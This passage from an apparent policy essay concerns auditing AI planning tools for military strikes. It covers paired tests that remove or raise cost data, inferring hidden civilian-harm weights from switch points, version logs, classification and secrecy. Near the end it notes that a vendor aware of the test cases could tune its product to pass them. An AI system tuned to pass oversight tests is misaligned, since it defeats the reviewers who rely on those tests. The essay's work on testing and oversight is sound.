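Paired tests avoid this problem because they examine what the system does. If a tester removes the retaliation data after the adversary's threat, the complete wrapper switches its recommendation from jamming to the night strike, so it evidently takes retaliation into account. The faulty wrapper recommends the night strike with or without the data.

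A recommendation can also stay the same when data is removed, even if the wrapper normally uses that data. The complete wrapper normally counts time and munitions in full, but it still recommends jamming when they are left out. The tool that offers only strikes recommends the night strike with or without retaliation data, so a tester who saw only the recommendation might wrongly conclude that the data was missing. Testers therefore need cases in which the factor being tested should decide the recommendation, and a separate check for missing options.

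Raising a cost gradually reveals more than removing it. Suppose the tester increases the expected civilian harm $h$ of the heavy strike in a wrapper without retaliation data. With weight $w$ on civilian harm, the heavy strike scores $9 - wh$ and the night strike $6 - 2w$, so the recommendation switches to the night strike when $h$ exceeds

$$h^* = 2 + \frac{3}{w}$$

The switch happens at 5 at full weight and at 14 at a quarter weight. If the other values are known, the tester can work out the weight from the switching point without seeing any code. A language model's answers vary, so the tester would have to repeat each run and look for the level of harm at which the model picks each strike half the time.

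Version logs help mainly after something has gone wrong. They could show that someone lowered the weight on Tuesday, and would let investigators rebuild Monday's system. They would show nothing unusual if the weight had been a quarter from the start. A log of software versions also wouldn't show that a database had gone years without an update, unless the log recorded the age of the data.

Government ownership gives officials the right to inspect and change the settings, but does not ensure that they will. The Pentagon owned the database that misidentified the Minab school, yet nobody corrected the error. Ownership is more useful when combined with regular paired tests, because officials can then fix the problems the tests find without negotiating a contract change.

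### Secrecy, gaming and delay

Integrators have a fair complaint about trade secrets, since prompts and workflows are a large part of what they sell. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, urged GSA to narrow its provisions on the ownership of data and intellectual property. Under the June draft, contractors would not have had to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, and under the final clause they keep their existing configurations and workflows. But a company can show a prompt to a government reviewer who is bound to keep it confidential. Paired tests reveal even less, because the reviewer needs only the answers.

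The state can examine its own planning tool even if classification prevents it from publishing the tool's data. However, a reviewer cleared to see the prompt may not be cleared to see the intelligence that the agent used. A reviewer with access to everything would be a security risk, so the Pentagon might need testers inside each restricted program who all use the same method. They could report how many recommendations changed without revealing the targets.

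The exact weights and limits should stay secret because an enemy could exploit them. If it knew that the software excluded any plan with expected civilian harm above 3, it could park its convoys closer to the village and raise the night strike's expected harm from 2 to 4. Both strikes would then disappear from the list.

The categories of cost that planning tools count are less sensitive than their weights, and disclosing one category could help deterrence. An official statement that the tools count retaliation might convince an adversary that its threats would be taken into account, without revealing how heavily retaliation is weighted. The adversary might not believe the statement, and some governments would rather not encourage threats at all.

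An integrator that knew the test cases could also tune its product to pass them, so the government would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

Delay is a serious objection in wartime, when a late correction can also get people killed. The 30 days' notice in GSA's clause would be far too slow for a battlefield application that changes every few weeks (the clause has separate rules for emergency changes). Automated tests can be much faster. Suppose the Pentagon keeps 200 planning problems, runs each with all the data and then with each of four costs removed, and repeats every run five times. At a minute each on 20 copies of the system, those 5,000 runs would take a little over four hours. If recommendations changed unexpectedly in ten of the problems and an officer spent half an hour on each, the review would take another five hours. For an urgent repair, the military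 could install the update first, test it overnight, and go back to the old version if the results were bad.
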